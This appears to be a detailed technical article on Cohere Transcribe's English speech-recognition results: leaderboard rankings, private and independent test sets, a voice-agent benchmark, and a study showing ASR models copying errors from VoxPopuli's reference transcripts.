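| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47 | 4.82 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 4.97 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 4.98 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 5.03 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.76 | 5.07 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52 | 5.10 |

Almost any narrow lead would disappear if the leader's best test were removed, but AMI is the only set whose removal drops Transcribe below second place. Without Earnings22, Transcribe's lead grows to 0.25 points, and without VoxPopuli it grows to 0.12. Without TED-LIUM, Zoom's model moves ahead by 0.05. Removing any one of the other four sets leaves Transcribe within 0.005 points of its nearest rival, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the scores.

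The equal weighting also affects the ranking. If each set counted in proportion to its hours, which is roughly like pooling all the words into one test, Zoom's model would lead with about 4.3 percent and Transcribe would come sixth of the nine with about 5.0. SPGISpeech would then make up 58 percent of the total, so the leaderboard would mostly rank models by how well they transcribe financial meetings. The macro-average is better for a general ranking, but it also happens to favor Transcribe.

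The dependence on AMI is mostly good for a company that wants to transcribe meetings, which Cohere names as one of the model's main uses. In an hour of talk at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words, the AMI error rates imply about 730 errors for Transcribe, 900 for Zoom's model and 1,440 for Whisper Large v3. Those differences are large enough for a reader to notice. Earnings22 and SPGISpeech, where several competitors did better, are more relevant to a buyer with an archive of earnings calls.

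AMI's recordings are also easier to transcribe than many office meetings. The *Granite-speech-4.1-2b* page on Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the test as AMI-IHM, where IHM stands for "individual headset microphones". Each participant wore a microphone close to the mouth, whereas a laptop in the middle of a table picks up echoes, rustling paper and several people at once. Most AMI meetings were also staged, with volunteers playing a team that designs a remote control.

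The leaderboard also ranks systems on long English recordings, which Transcribe's software has to split. These include earnings calls, interviews and talks, but no meetings. Srivastav and colleagues list Transcribe fifth, with an average word error rate of 9.73 percent. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 leads with 7.32, followed by closed systems from AssemblyAI, Speechmatics and Rev AI. The Speechmatics and Rev AI systems were well behind Transcribe on short clips, at 6.91 and 7.12 percent. Transcribe was the best open model on long recordings, a full percentage point ahead of NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3. Srivastav and colleagues don't know why the closed systems do better on long recordings, but they suggest tuning for particular kinds of audio and note that how a system splits recordings can affect its score.

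### A small decoder against the language models

In November 2025 Srivastav and colleagues reported that the most accurate English models combined a Conformer encoder with a large language model (LLM) decoder. Their examples were Canary Qwen, Granite Speech 3.3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal. They concluded that "integrating LLM reasoning can significantly boost ASR accuracy".

Transcribe fits only half of that description, because its small decoder did not start out as a language model. In the version of their paper that includes Transcribe, Srivastav and colleagues say the models with the best averages combine Conformer encoders with transformer decoders, "either custom or LLM-based".

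The broader wording fits the March ranking, but Transcribe is the only model near the top that it adds. Six of the first ten models used a language model as the decoder. Zoom and ElevenLabs don't disclose their designs, and the tenth model, NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, uses a different and much faster type of decoder. The next-highest model built like Transcribe was NVIDIA's Canary 1B, at 6.50 percent.

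Transcribe shows that a speech model can reach the top without a pretrained language model, but not that the small decoder made it accurate. Canary 1B has the same basic architecture and scored more than a point worse. Transcribe has twice as many parameters and trained on about six times as much transcribed speech, and either difference could account for much of the gap. If the data helped, that would fit Cohere's decision to spend most of its effort on the data.

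### Who has led since

Transcribe was one of several open models to take the lead within about half a year, each by a small margin:

| Leading open model | Date of the result | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | November 2025 | 5.63 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | Before 26 March 2026 | 5.52 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 26 March 2026 | 5.42 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | April 2026 | 5.33 |

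IBM wrote in *Granite 4.0 1B Speech*, its announcement on Hugging Face, that the smaller model had recently ranked first. By the time Transcribe arrived, Zoom's closed model was ahead of IBM's, so Cohere took the overall lead from Zoom and the lead among open models from IBM.

IBM soon retook first place. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* gave Granite Speech 4.1 2B an error rate of 5.33 percent and placed it "among the top models". MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, ranked it first, as did Codesota's *Granite Speech 4.1 2B*, which describes the score as a mean over eight datasets. The copy of IBM's documentation in Replicate's *granite-speech-4.1-2b* dates the leaderboard comparison to April 2026, so Transcribe seems to have held first place for only a few weeks.

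The new leader, Granite Speech 4.1 2B, had a better average than Transcribe but did not beat it on every test set. In the scores Codesota lists, it was level with Transcribe on AMI, at 8.1 percent, and nearly level on LibriSpeech, at 1.3. It was worse on SPGISpeech (3.8 against 3.08), GigaSpeech (9.8 against 9.33) and TED-LIUM (3.1 against 2.49). To reach an average of 5.33, it must have been about 2.5 points better than Transcribe on Earnings22, VoxPopuli and the noisier LibriSpeech set combined. Most of that probably came from Earnings22, where IBM's previous model already had the lowest error rate in Cohere's table by a wide margin. If so, IBM's first place was largely due to five hours of earnings calls, as Cohere's had been to nine hours of meetings. With Granite, the top model again used a language model as its decoder, as in November 2025.

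NVIDIA (2026) released a much larger open model, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, on 28 October. It has 34 billion parameters, of which about 4.3 billion are active per token (PyTorchKR, *NVIDIA, 40개 언어 받아쓰기와 화자 구분, 번역을 한 모델로 처리하는 Nemotron 3.5*, 2026). Its decoder is a language model, but its encoder has 32 ordinary transformer layers. It covers 40 languages, can label the speakers in 13 of them and can timestamp each word. Cohere's own successor, Transcribe 2, followed in December.

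In May 2026 Hugging Face added private test sets, which developers can't download, to the leaderboard but left them out of the default average. Users can switch test sets on and off, and the "Rank Δ" column shows how far each model moves in the ranking. In August, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, 2026) examined whether models are fitted to the public test sets.

Bezzam, Banga and colleagues later added Indian English recordings and a Hindi test to the leaderboard (*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*), and Bezzam announced the addition of Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026 (*Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). A newer average is comparable with Transcribe's 5.42 only if it covers the same eight test sets.

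On 2 December the leaderboard also began to report how many marked items, such as phone numbers, file paths and commands, a reader could recover from the transcript, alongside the WER, which treats all words alike. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes the test set of 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 such items. Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER of about 10 percent on the recordings, but Whisper preserved 87 percent of the items and Parakeet 79 percent, a far wider gap than any between the leaders' average error rates.

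NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available*, last updated on 10 July 2026, still recommends Canary Qwen for English, citing its 5.63 percent word error rate. By then, Granite 4.0 1B, Transcribe and Granite Speech 4.1 2B had all scored better on the same eight tests.

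## Independent tests on other recordings

On recordings outside the eight public sets, Transcribe has often been one of the better models, but it hasn't led any comparison that included many other models. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a higher average error rate than Transcribe on the public sets (5.76 percent against 5.42), but it did better in three of the four independent tests that included both. In the fourth, which used speech recorded in MRI scanners, each model did better on some of the recordings.

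### The leaderboard's private recordings

The private sets that Hugging Face added to the leaderboard in May 2026 contain about 30 hours of English from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. There are 11 sets, with speakers from five countries:

| Company | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | 4 sets, 5.4 hours (American, Australian, Canadian, Indian) | 3 sets, 4.7 hours (American, Indian) |
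| DataoceanAI | 2 sets, 4.9 hours (American, British) | 2 sets, 14.8 hours (American, British) |

Hugging Face calculates the private average by averaging the scores on each company's sets, then averaging the two results, so Appen's 10 hours count as much as DataoceanAI's 20. Four more columns show plain averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and all other accents. Hugging Face withholds scores for individual sets so that developers can't raise their average by targeting one company's data or one accent.

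Both companies also sell speech recordings for training. Wei Chu, a speech researcher, pointed this out in a comment on the announcement and urged extra caution about using their data in evaluations. Hugging Face agreed and said this was why it had kept the private sets out of the default average. It has also asked both companies not to supply the test recordings to their clients. A client could still own similar recordings, and Hugging Face accepts that these might help a model. It relies on having more than one supplier to limit the advantage, but there are only two, so a developer who had bought from one could have an advantage in half the private average.

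Appen (2026) published some of the resulting rankings in a blog post. That post, Appen's press release and Hugging Face's announcement all omit Transcribe's private average, its four sub-scores and its change of rank. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the best private average in the published rankings, at 8.46 percent, followed by AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro at 8.81 and Zoom Scribe v1 at 9.12. Transcribe was not in the top three, so its private average was no better than 9.12.

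Appen also shows how the ranking changes when a user adds the private read and conversational columns to the eight public ones. Zoom's model rose from fourth place to first, with an average of 6.24 percent, and the public leader, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B, dropped to second, so Transcribe placed third at best. If all ten columns count equally, Zoom's model averaged about 9.3 percent on the two private ones, and Transcribe must have averaged at least 9.5 percent.

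In Appen's view, such shifts expose models whose public scores overstate how well they generalise. The evidence for this is weak in Transcribe's case. Transcribe led Zoom's model by only 0.05 points on the public sets, so doing 0.2 points worse on the private columns would have been enough to fall behind. The result for Qwen3-ASR is stronger evidence, because that model trailed Transcribe by a third of a point on the public sets and beat it by at least 0.66 points on the private ones. Even that gap may partly reflect the type of speech, since spontaneous conversation makes up nearly half of the private average, while the public sets lean towards read and prepared speech.

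### An index with corrected transcripts

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the services that host them, measured a 4.6 percent error rate for Transcribe on its AA-WER v2 index. In November 2026, 42 of the 61 other entries had lower error rates. The lowest was 1.7 percent, for a preview of Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR.

Half of the index comes from AgentTalk, Artificial Analysis's own test set, and a quarter each from cleaned versions of VoxPopuli and Earnings22, two of the leaderboard's public sets. Artificial Analysis does not explain the cleaning next to its scores, but errors in the reference transcripts are a likely reason. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests from the voice AI company Hume AI, reports errors in VoxPopuli's references that people confirmed.

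Many of the models ahead of Transcribe are newer, but some are older models that it had beaten on the public leaderboard:

| Model | Host in the AA-WER test | AA-WER v2 | Public leaderboard, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.2 | 5.83 |
| Whisper Large v3 | fal.ai | 4.1 | 7.44 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Replicate | 4.3 | 5.63 |
| Whisper Large v3 | Together AI | 4.5 | 7.44 |
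| Cohere Transcribe | Cohere | 4.6 | 5.42 |
| Whisper Large v3 | Replicate | 10.1 | 7.44 |

The choice of recordings probably explains part of the reversal. The index leaves out AMI and both LibriSpeech sets, where Transcribe did best, and keeps Earnings22, where it did less well. The index also uses full-length earnings calls for models that can handle them. Artificial Analysis lists the models for which it had to cut the calls into shorter pieces, and Transcribe isn't one of them, so Transcribe's score seems to include any errors caused by Cohere's own splitting.

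These results call for caution because the three error rates for Whisper Large v3 range from 4.1 to 10.1 percent, so the way a host prepares the audio can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis tested Transcribe only through Cohere's API, and running the weights with other software could give a different result. Still, there is little support here for expecting Transcribe's first place on the leaderboard to carry over to other English recordings, since Scribe v2 made less than half as many errors.

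### Music, noise and accents

Ayllon and colleagues also tested 40 recognisers on about 17 hours of English with accents, strong emotions, background sound or natural conversation. At least three people reviewed and corrected a machine-written transcript of each clip, and a further step settled their disagreements. The researchers scored the results by the Open ASR Leaderboard's rules. Hume AI keeps these test sets private, but three of the four use audio from public online videos, which developers could have collected for training.

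Transcribe was among the ten best systems. ElevenLabs Scribe had the lowest average error rate, at 6.72 percent, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the best open model, at 7.43 percent. Ayllon and colleagues give only one exact score for Transcribe in their text, an error rate of 3.96 percent on speech over music. That was the highest in the top ten, where Scribe had the lowest at 2.63 percent, but it was better than the median of 4.84 percent for all systems. The music set has only 145 clips, or roughly 13 minutes of audio. At 150 words a minute, Scribe and Transcribe differ by about 25 word errors.

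Background noise such as traffic and crowd chatter caused many more errors than music. The ten best systems had error rates between 12.46 and 19.51 percent with this noise, so Transcribe got at least about one word in eight wrong. All ten also had higher error rates on joyful or excited speech than on angry or fearful speech, by 3.25 to 5.14 percentage points. Ayllon and colleagues suspect that training collections contain too little cheerful speech.

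The British bank NatWest tested accents more closely. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) had 90 people read out questions for a banking assistant, such as how much they had spent at a certain shop. The 2,919 recordings total just under four hours. Each recogniser transcribed them clean and with five kinds of degradation: noise, competing voices, echo, telephone sound and the distortion of various devices.

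Haq and colleagues call one system "Cohere Offline", name no version and describe its architecture as undisclosed, although Cohere had published it. The system was almost certainly Transcribe, since Cohere's only other speech model at the time was the Arabic one. It had the third-lowest error rate of 11 configurations, behind two ways of running Qwen3-ASR. These are some of the error rates in percent, averaged over all six conditions:

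| Model | Non-British | Scottish | Southern English | Other British | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whole recordings | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Cohere Offline | 14.5 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 16.7 |

Cohere's model performed fairly evenly across accent groups, with a gap of 1.6 points between the best and the worst. Its error rate was also slightly lower than the 16.1 percent of a smaller NVIDIA model that NatWest had trained further on British banking questions. The rates are high mainly because most of the test conditions are difficult. The average across all systems was 6.0 percent on clean recordings and 28.6 percent with device distortion. The reference transcripts are the prompts that people read aloud, so a speaker's mistake that NatWest's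 quality check missed counts against the recogniser.

NatWest then gave each transcript to a language model to turn into a database query. With Cohere's transcripts, 70.1 percent of the queries were correct in every field, compared with 73.7 percent with Qwen's. This 3.6-point gap is smaller than the 4.2-point gap in word error rate, so the language model evidently produced correct queries despite many of the extra errors, even though one wrong date or shop name can make a query wrong.

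The NatWest recordings all started out clean, but many office recordings come from a microphone across the room. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) simulated this by recording 15 people reading sentences in a room without echoes, then computing how the sentences would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise. For the 15 leading systems, the average error rate rose from 4.4 percent with the microphone close to the mouth to 10.1 percent in a room with little noise and 41.3 percent in a room with a lot. Systems that were within 1.6 points of each other on the close recordings were almost 29 points apart in the noisiest rooms. The paper describes the systems as a group and doesn't rank them by name, so its averages don't show how accurate Transcribe is at a distance. They do show that a low error rate on headset recordings, such as those in AMI, is a poor guide to accuracy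 on distant speech.

### Speech from inside an MRI scanner

Chou, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested Transcribe, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Whisper Large v3 on five collections of very noisy speech in *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*. Speech researchers film the tongue and throat with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) while a person talks, and the soundtrack picks up the scanner's loud, regular noise. The team studied whether noise-removal software makes such recordings more useful. The table gives the error rates in percent before they applied the software. All the recordings except those in the first row had already gone through some standard noise reduction.

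| Recordings | Speakers | Transcribe | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long recordings of one man, untreated | 1 | 5.57 | 6.29 | 11.35 |
| The same recordings, treated | 1 | 6.05 | 4.33 | 6.09 |
| Read sentences | 10 | 6.58 | 6.86 | 7.32 |
| Word lists and reading passages | 75 | 9.93 | 10.87 | 12.47 |
| Actors expressing four emotions | 10 | 21.61 | 6.08 | 30.70 |
| Children and a few adults | 14 | 30.41 | 27.56 | 46.46 |

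Most of the differences between Transcribe and Qwen3-ASR are small compared with the uncertainty. On the read sentences, for example, the 95 percent interval around each model's score extends more than 3.5 points in either direction. The clear exception is the acted emotional speech, where Transcribe's interval runs from about 15 to 28 percent and Qwen's from about 4 to 8. Emotion may not be the cause, because the clips also contain scanner noise and last under four seconds on average. Chou and colleagues report only total error rates, so it is unclear whether Transcribe misheard words or added ones nobody spoke.

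A noise-removal program called Denoiser raised Transcribe's error rate on the untreated recordings from 5.57 to 7.77 percent, and more than doubled it on the read sentences, from 6.58 to 14.25 percent. NVIDIA's RE-USE did better, lowering the rate on four of the five treated collections, but never by more than 1.3 points. The standard treatment did not lower Transcribe's error rate on the one man's recordings, though the other two recognisers made fewer errors after it. Cohere trained Transcribe on speech with added noise, which may be why cleaning helps it less. Someone with noisy recordings should probably try Transcribe on the original audio before cleaning it.

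Chou and colleagues also compared groups of speakers. In the 75-speaker collection, Transcribe's error rate was 8.96 percent for people whose first language was English and 11.64 percent for the others. The 2.7-point gap was smaller than Qwen's 4.5 and Whisper's 4.4, but the researchers gave no uncertainty intervals for these gaps. Transcribe's error rate was 35.62 percent for 11 children aged six to eight and 12.96 percent for adults. The size of that difference is very uncertain because there were only three adults.

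These rates aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, because Chou and colleagues did not standardise numbers or spelling before scoring.

### As part of a voice agent

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested 12 complete voice agents, which listen to a caller, carry out a task and answer aloud. One of them used Cohere Transcribe to recognise speech, Google's Gemma-4-26B as its language model and Voxtral to speak the replies. The team, from the software company ServiceNow, wrote 213 scenarios about airline bookings, human resources in health care and IT support. A simulated caller with an artificial voice went through each scenario five times with every agent.

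A task counted as complete only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state. The system with Cohere's recogniser did this in 33.8 percent of conversations, the lowest rate of the 12 systems. But it was relatively quick, taking less than 2.7 seconds on average to reply when it had to look something up or change a record. The three most accurate systems of the same three-part type took more than five seconds.

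The completion rate doesn't isolate Transcribe's performance, because no two systems differ only in their recogniser. The other parts also affect the rate. Of two systems that used Deepgram's Nova-3 recogniser, one completed 60.9 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.4, and the other completed 46.5 percent with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and a different voice. A system with NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser reached 63.7 percent, but it used Gemma-4-31B, a larger relative of the model paired with Transcribe.

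Some evidence suggests that the recogniser was part of the problem. Bogavelli and colleagues measured how often each three-part system correctly transcribed key items such as names, dates and confirmation codes. Across the seven systems, this share correlated closely with task completion (r = 0.93). Systems that got fewer than 70 percent of the items right completed 37 percent of their tasks on average, compared with 60 percent for the rest. The system with Transcribe completed the fewest tasks, so it was probably in the weaker group. But seven systems is a small sample, and the same pattern would appear if developers paired weaker recognisers with weaker language models.

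A direct test would keep Gemma and Voxtral and replace only the recogniser. It would also need human callers, since a model's accuracy may differ between artificial and real voices. When the simulated callers spoke with a French accent over coffee-shop noise, the task completion rate of the three-part systems fell by an average of 19 percentage points. The rate fell by no more than five points for the agents that process speech without a separate recogniser.

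## Experiments on whether models fit themselves to the benchmark

Private test sets can show that a model makes more mistakes on new recordings, but not why, since the new recordings may simply be harder. In August 2026 Hume AI published a different kind of test, based mainly on the public recordings, in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 11 open models clips whose audio gives no good reason to write what the reference transcript contains. A model that often writes it anyway must be relying on something other than the spoken words. Transcribe copied more of the errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts than any other model in the study.

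The researchers define benchmark optimization as a gain in a benchmark score that comes from the benchmark's peculiarities rather than better transcription, whether or not the developer intended it. Hugging Face uses "benchmaxxing" for more deliberate practices, such as training on the public test sets or looking for training data that closely resembles them.

Developers of older speech systems sometimes wrote separate text clean-up rules for each benchmark to match its spelling. Benchmarks that apply one normaliser to every model ended this practice. But a large model can learn the conventions of several test sets during training and switch between them based on how a recording sounds. A shared normaliser can't correct for this when the conventions call for different words.

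### Copying mistakes in the reference transcripts

Most of the study uses VoxPopuli, the leaderboard's five hours of European Parliament speeches, because its reference transcripts contain many errors. In one example, the speaker says "in a role" but the reference has "in a position", so a model is scored as correct only if it writes "position". The words sound so different that a model would rarely write "position" just by mishearing.

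To find such errors, the team used a panel of four models: Kimi-Audio 7B, Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, Voxtral Mini 3B and Moonshine Streaming. It chose them for their low phoneme error rates, which measure wrong sounds instead of wrong words. Where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way, the team treated the reference as wrong. This gave 1,113 corrections (586 substitutions, 441 deletions and 86 insertions), which affect 745 clips, or 40 percent of the total, and about 3 percent of the words.

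The four models on the panel could share a bias, so the team compared a subset of their corrections with the human-corrected transcripts in Artificial Analysis's cleaned version of VoxPopuli. The human corrections included 93 percent of the panel's. The team scored each panel member only on errors that the other three had flagged, because otherwise its rate would be zero by definition.

The table shows the percentage of reference errors that each model copied:

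| Model | VoxPopuli, errors found by the panel | VoxPopuli, errors marked by people | New parliamentary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 42 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 38 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 14 | 10 |
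| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The top six models in the table also had the six lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4 and 5.8 percent on the June 2026 leaderboard. The other five had rates of 6.5 percent or more and copied at most 10 percent of the errors the panel found. Every copied error lowers a model's word error rate, which explains part of this relationship.

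The rates are higher for errors marked by people, but the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Transcribe's 52 percent is 253 out of 483 errors, and the total varies by model, presumably because the team left out places where a model wrote neither version. Still, the models rank in almost the same order in both columns, and Transcribe is clearly first in each.

For the last column, the team collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all 11 models had been trained, and followed VoxPopuli's original procedure. Kimi-Audio and Voxtral copied more errors on these recordings than on VoxPopuli, so the errors in the new references may be easier to make by accident. Even so, Transcribe's rate fell from 30 to 12 percent, which put it exactly in the middle of the 11 models.

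### "Thank you, Mr President"

In one VoxPopuli clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and then complains about a procedure. The reference transcript omits "Thank you", as do the transcripts from Transcribe and the other five models with high copying rates. The reference has 16 words, so a perfect transcript would have two insertions and a word error rate of 12.5 percent. A transcript with the same omission as the reference could score zero.

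The team then used speech synthesis software to produce the full sentence, including "Thank you", in other voices. Lebryk lists the results in a summary of the study:

| Voice | How Transcribe began | Models that omitted "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | Mr President | 6 of 11 |
| Clone of the same speaker | Mr President | 5 of 11 |
| Clone of a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models' training | Thank you, Mr President | 1 of 11 |
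| Generic synthetic voice | Thank you, Mr President | 0 of 11 |

Transcribe can therefore transcribe the phrase, even in this sentence, but omitted it when the sentence was spoken in a cloned voice from the test set. Recognising the original sound file can't alone explain the omission, because the clone was a new recording. Memory of the text alone doesn't explain it either, since the sentence was the same in all four versions.

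Transcribe did the same in other speeches that open with this courtesy. It left the words out of every full clip, but wrote them 94 percent of the time when the team cut the audio down to the opening. Whisper Large v3 included them every time in both conditions. Judging by the percentages, this test probably used only 18 or 19 clips, so the 94 percent is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from zero.

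### Silenced numbers

The researchers also created their own test cases by silencing numbers in the recordings. They used software to locate each spoken number, then silenced it plus a 120-millisecond safety margin, along with any other mention of the same number in the clip. They left out the number "one" because it is too easy to guess.

A model can guess some numbers from the rest of the sentence, so the team also measured how much the remaining sound helped. It called this measure the audio lift:

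λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / |r|

Here r is the missing number as written in the reference, x is the clip with only the number silenced, x₀ is the same clip with all sound removed, and |r| is the length of r in characters. The model receives the correct surrounding text in both cases. A positive lift means the remaining sound made the correct number more probable.

Transcribe's lift averaged 1.52 per character on the real recordings. For a four-digit year, that multiplies the probability of the right answer by e^(4 × 1.52), or about 440. When a generic voice read the same sentences, the lift was 0.54 per character, which multiplies the probability by about 9.

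A positive lift may have nothing to do with the benchmark, because complete silence is an unusual input for a speech model and may make its predictions worse than ordinary speech would. Whisper copied the fewest reference errors and also had a positive lift, but its lift rose from 0.70 with the real voices to 1.01 with the generic voice. Transcribe's lift fell with the generic voice, which is better evidence of fitting to the benchmark because the sentences and the missing numbers stayed the same.

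Transcribe wrote the exact silenced number in 27 percent of 92 VoxPopuli cases. The researchers classed 62 of the 92 numbers as especially hard to guess, using a threshold at which a four-digit year would have had a probability of less than one in a million in a silent clip. Transcribe recovered 36 percent of the hard numbers, or about 22, but only about three of the 30 easier ones. If it had guessed from the sentence alone, it should have recovered a larger share of the easier numbers. Canary Qwen recovered 24 percent of the hard numbers and Moonshine recovered none.

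In another comparison, which used different clips, Transcribe recovered 18.5 percent of the numbers in VoxPopuli and 7.4 percent of those in the new parliamentary recordings. On LibriSpeech, the leading models recovered up to about 40 percent.

In one of Lebryk's examples, the reference reads "we voted on more than 1 amendments to the 2011 draft budget", but the speaker said "one thousand six hundred" amendments. The team had silenced "2011" in the audio. Transcribe wrote "more than 1 amendments", matching the reference, while Whisper and Qwen3-ASR wrote "1,600". One of the 11 models supplied the silenced year. That could be a lucky guess in a debate about a budget, so the rates are stronger evidence than this example.

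Some models can recover silenced numbers, which suggests that they draw on information in the benchmark recordings beyond the words. This doesn't directly improve their leaderboard scores, because nothing is silenced in the leaderboard's recordings.

### Spelling that changes with the test set

Some words have two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's use "Mister". Within LibriSpeech, some references have the older spelling "any one" and others have "anyone".

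For each pair, the team calculated how often a model matched the reference when the reference used one spelling and how often when it used the other, and called the lower figure the "switch rate". A model that always writes "anyone" has a switch rate of zero. A model that chooses at random gets at most about 50 percent, so a much higher rate means something in the clip predicts the spelling.

Eight of the 11 models had a switch rate above 50 percent on "any one" and "anyone". Six were significantly above 50 percent on "Mr" and "Mister", and some reached about 90 percent. Whisper, Phi-4 and Voxtral never wrote "Mister", so their switch rate on that pair was zero.

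The spelling results are weaker evidence of inflated scores than the copied errors. OpenAI's normaliser for Whisper, which the leaderboard's closely follows, turns "Mr" into "mister", so switching between the two probably has no effect on the ranking. Writing "anyone" for "any one" does count as two errors, a substitution and a deletion. But the older spelling may be more common in older prose, and a model could legitimately predict it from the surrounding words.

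### What triggers the copying

The researchers next changed the audio around the errors. They first cut each clip down to the disputed words, with one word and a quarter of a second on either side. In a separate test they kept the whole clip and added eight seconds of unrelated conversation at the end. In a third they altered the model's internal calculations, as described below. These are the percentages of reference errors that five of the models copied:

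| Model | Whole clip | Short excerpt | Conversation added | Internal signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |

Transcribe copied far fewer errors after the team added a conversation, although all the original speech remained. Adding eight seconds from another VoxPopuli clip instead made no difference, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The encoder's attention layers allow sound at the end of a clip to affect the transcript of the opening words.

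The team also tried to start the copying by adding VoxPopuli audio to synthetic speech. When the synthetic speech used cloned voices of the new parliamentary speakers, this raised Transcribe's rate by 6.6 percentage points more than adding other speech did (95 percent interval 4.6 to 8.7). With generic voices, the difference was only 1.5 points. Stopping the copying was therefore much easier than starting it, and a few seconds of benchmark audio explain only part of the effect.

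Background noise hardly affected how often Transcribe copied the errors. It still copied 29 percent of them with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, and 26 percent with room echo. The same noise reduced Canary Qwen's rate from 22 to 3 percent and Parakeet's from 17 to 4. Transcribe's training on noisy speech may also have made its response to the benchmark's sound more robust. A new test made by adding noise to VoxPopuli would therefore probably preserve Transcribe's advantage.

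### Steering the encoder

The last column of the table comes from activation steering, which alters activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. If a direction in the space of these numbers corresponds to the sound of VoxPopuli, the researchers can strengthen or remove it and see whether the transcript changes.

They found the direction with 22 recordings from the new parliamentary collection. They made two versions of each, one followed by five seconds of VoxPopuli and the other by five seconds of audiobook speech. They then averaged the encoder's activations over the original part of each clip, leaving out the added speech, and subtracted the audiobook average from the VoxPopuli average. The result, scaled to length one, is the direction d. For an activation vector h, the two interventions are

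adding the direction: h′ = h + αd

removing the direction: h′ = h − (h · d)d

where α sets the strength. In Transcribe, removal worked best at layer 37 of the encoder. It changed 303 copied errors, or 88 percent of the total, to what the speaker had said, and at most 11 changed the other way. By the researchers' main measure, copying fell by 82 to 92 percent in Transcribe, Canary Qwen and Parakeet. Random directions had no comparable effect.

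The models' word error rates rose when the team scored these new transcripts against the original references, but fell by 25 to 40 percent when it used the corrected references. The intervention made the transcripts more accurate but worsened their benchmark scores, which is strong evidence that copying had improved the original scores.

Adding the direction had a smaller effect. On generic voices, it raised Transcribe's copying rate from about 11 of 707 errors (2 percent) to 51 (7 percent). Removing the direction also cut Transcribe's recoveries of silenced numbers from 16 to 8 out of 157, although the team had not used any silenced numbers to find it. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

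Steering does not work equally well on every design. It had a partial effect on Granite and none on Phi-4, and it disrupted Higgs Audio's transcripts before it had any useful effect. Transcribe, Canary Qwen and Parakeet all have Fast Conformer encoders, and Transcribe's code reuses Parakeet's encoder configuration, according to OpenVoiceOS. The clean result may therefore depend on that type of encoder. Phi-4 responded strongly to the added conversation, so it does react to the sound of a clip, but perhaps mainly in its decoder.

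The decoder also plays a part in Transcribe. When the team replaced the encoder's vectors for a disputed phrase with vectors computed from that phrase alone, words that had come only from the reference often disappeared. But words that Transcribe had left out, such as "Thank you", were still missing, even though the new vectors represented them properly. The decoder omitted them, apparently because of the vectors for the rest of the clip.

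### Where the behaviour could come from

These experiments do not show that Cohere trained Transcribe on the test recordings. Lebryk and colleagues tested finished models and say they do not fully understand how the behaviour arises in training. The possible causes they mention are leaked test data, memorisation, and developers using benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model.

Familiarity with particular speakers' voices doesn't explain the copying. In the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli, 40 percent of the speakers in the test portion also appear in the training portion, but the six models with high copying rates copied 22 percent of the errors for these speakers and 26 percent for the others.

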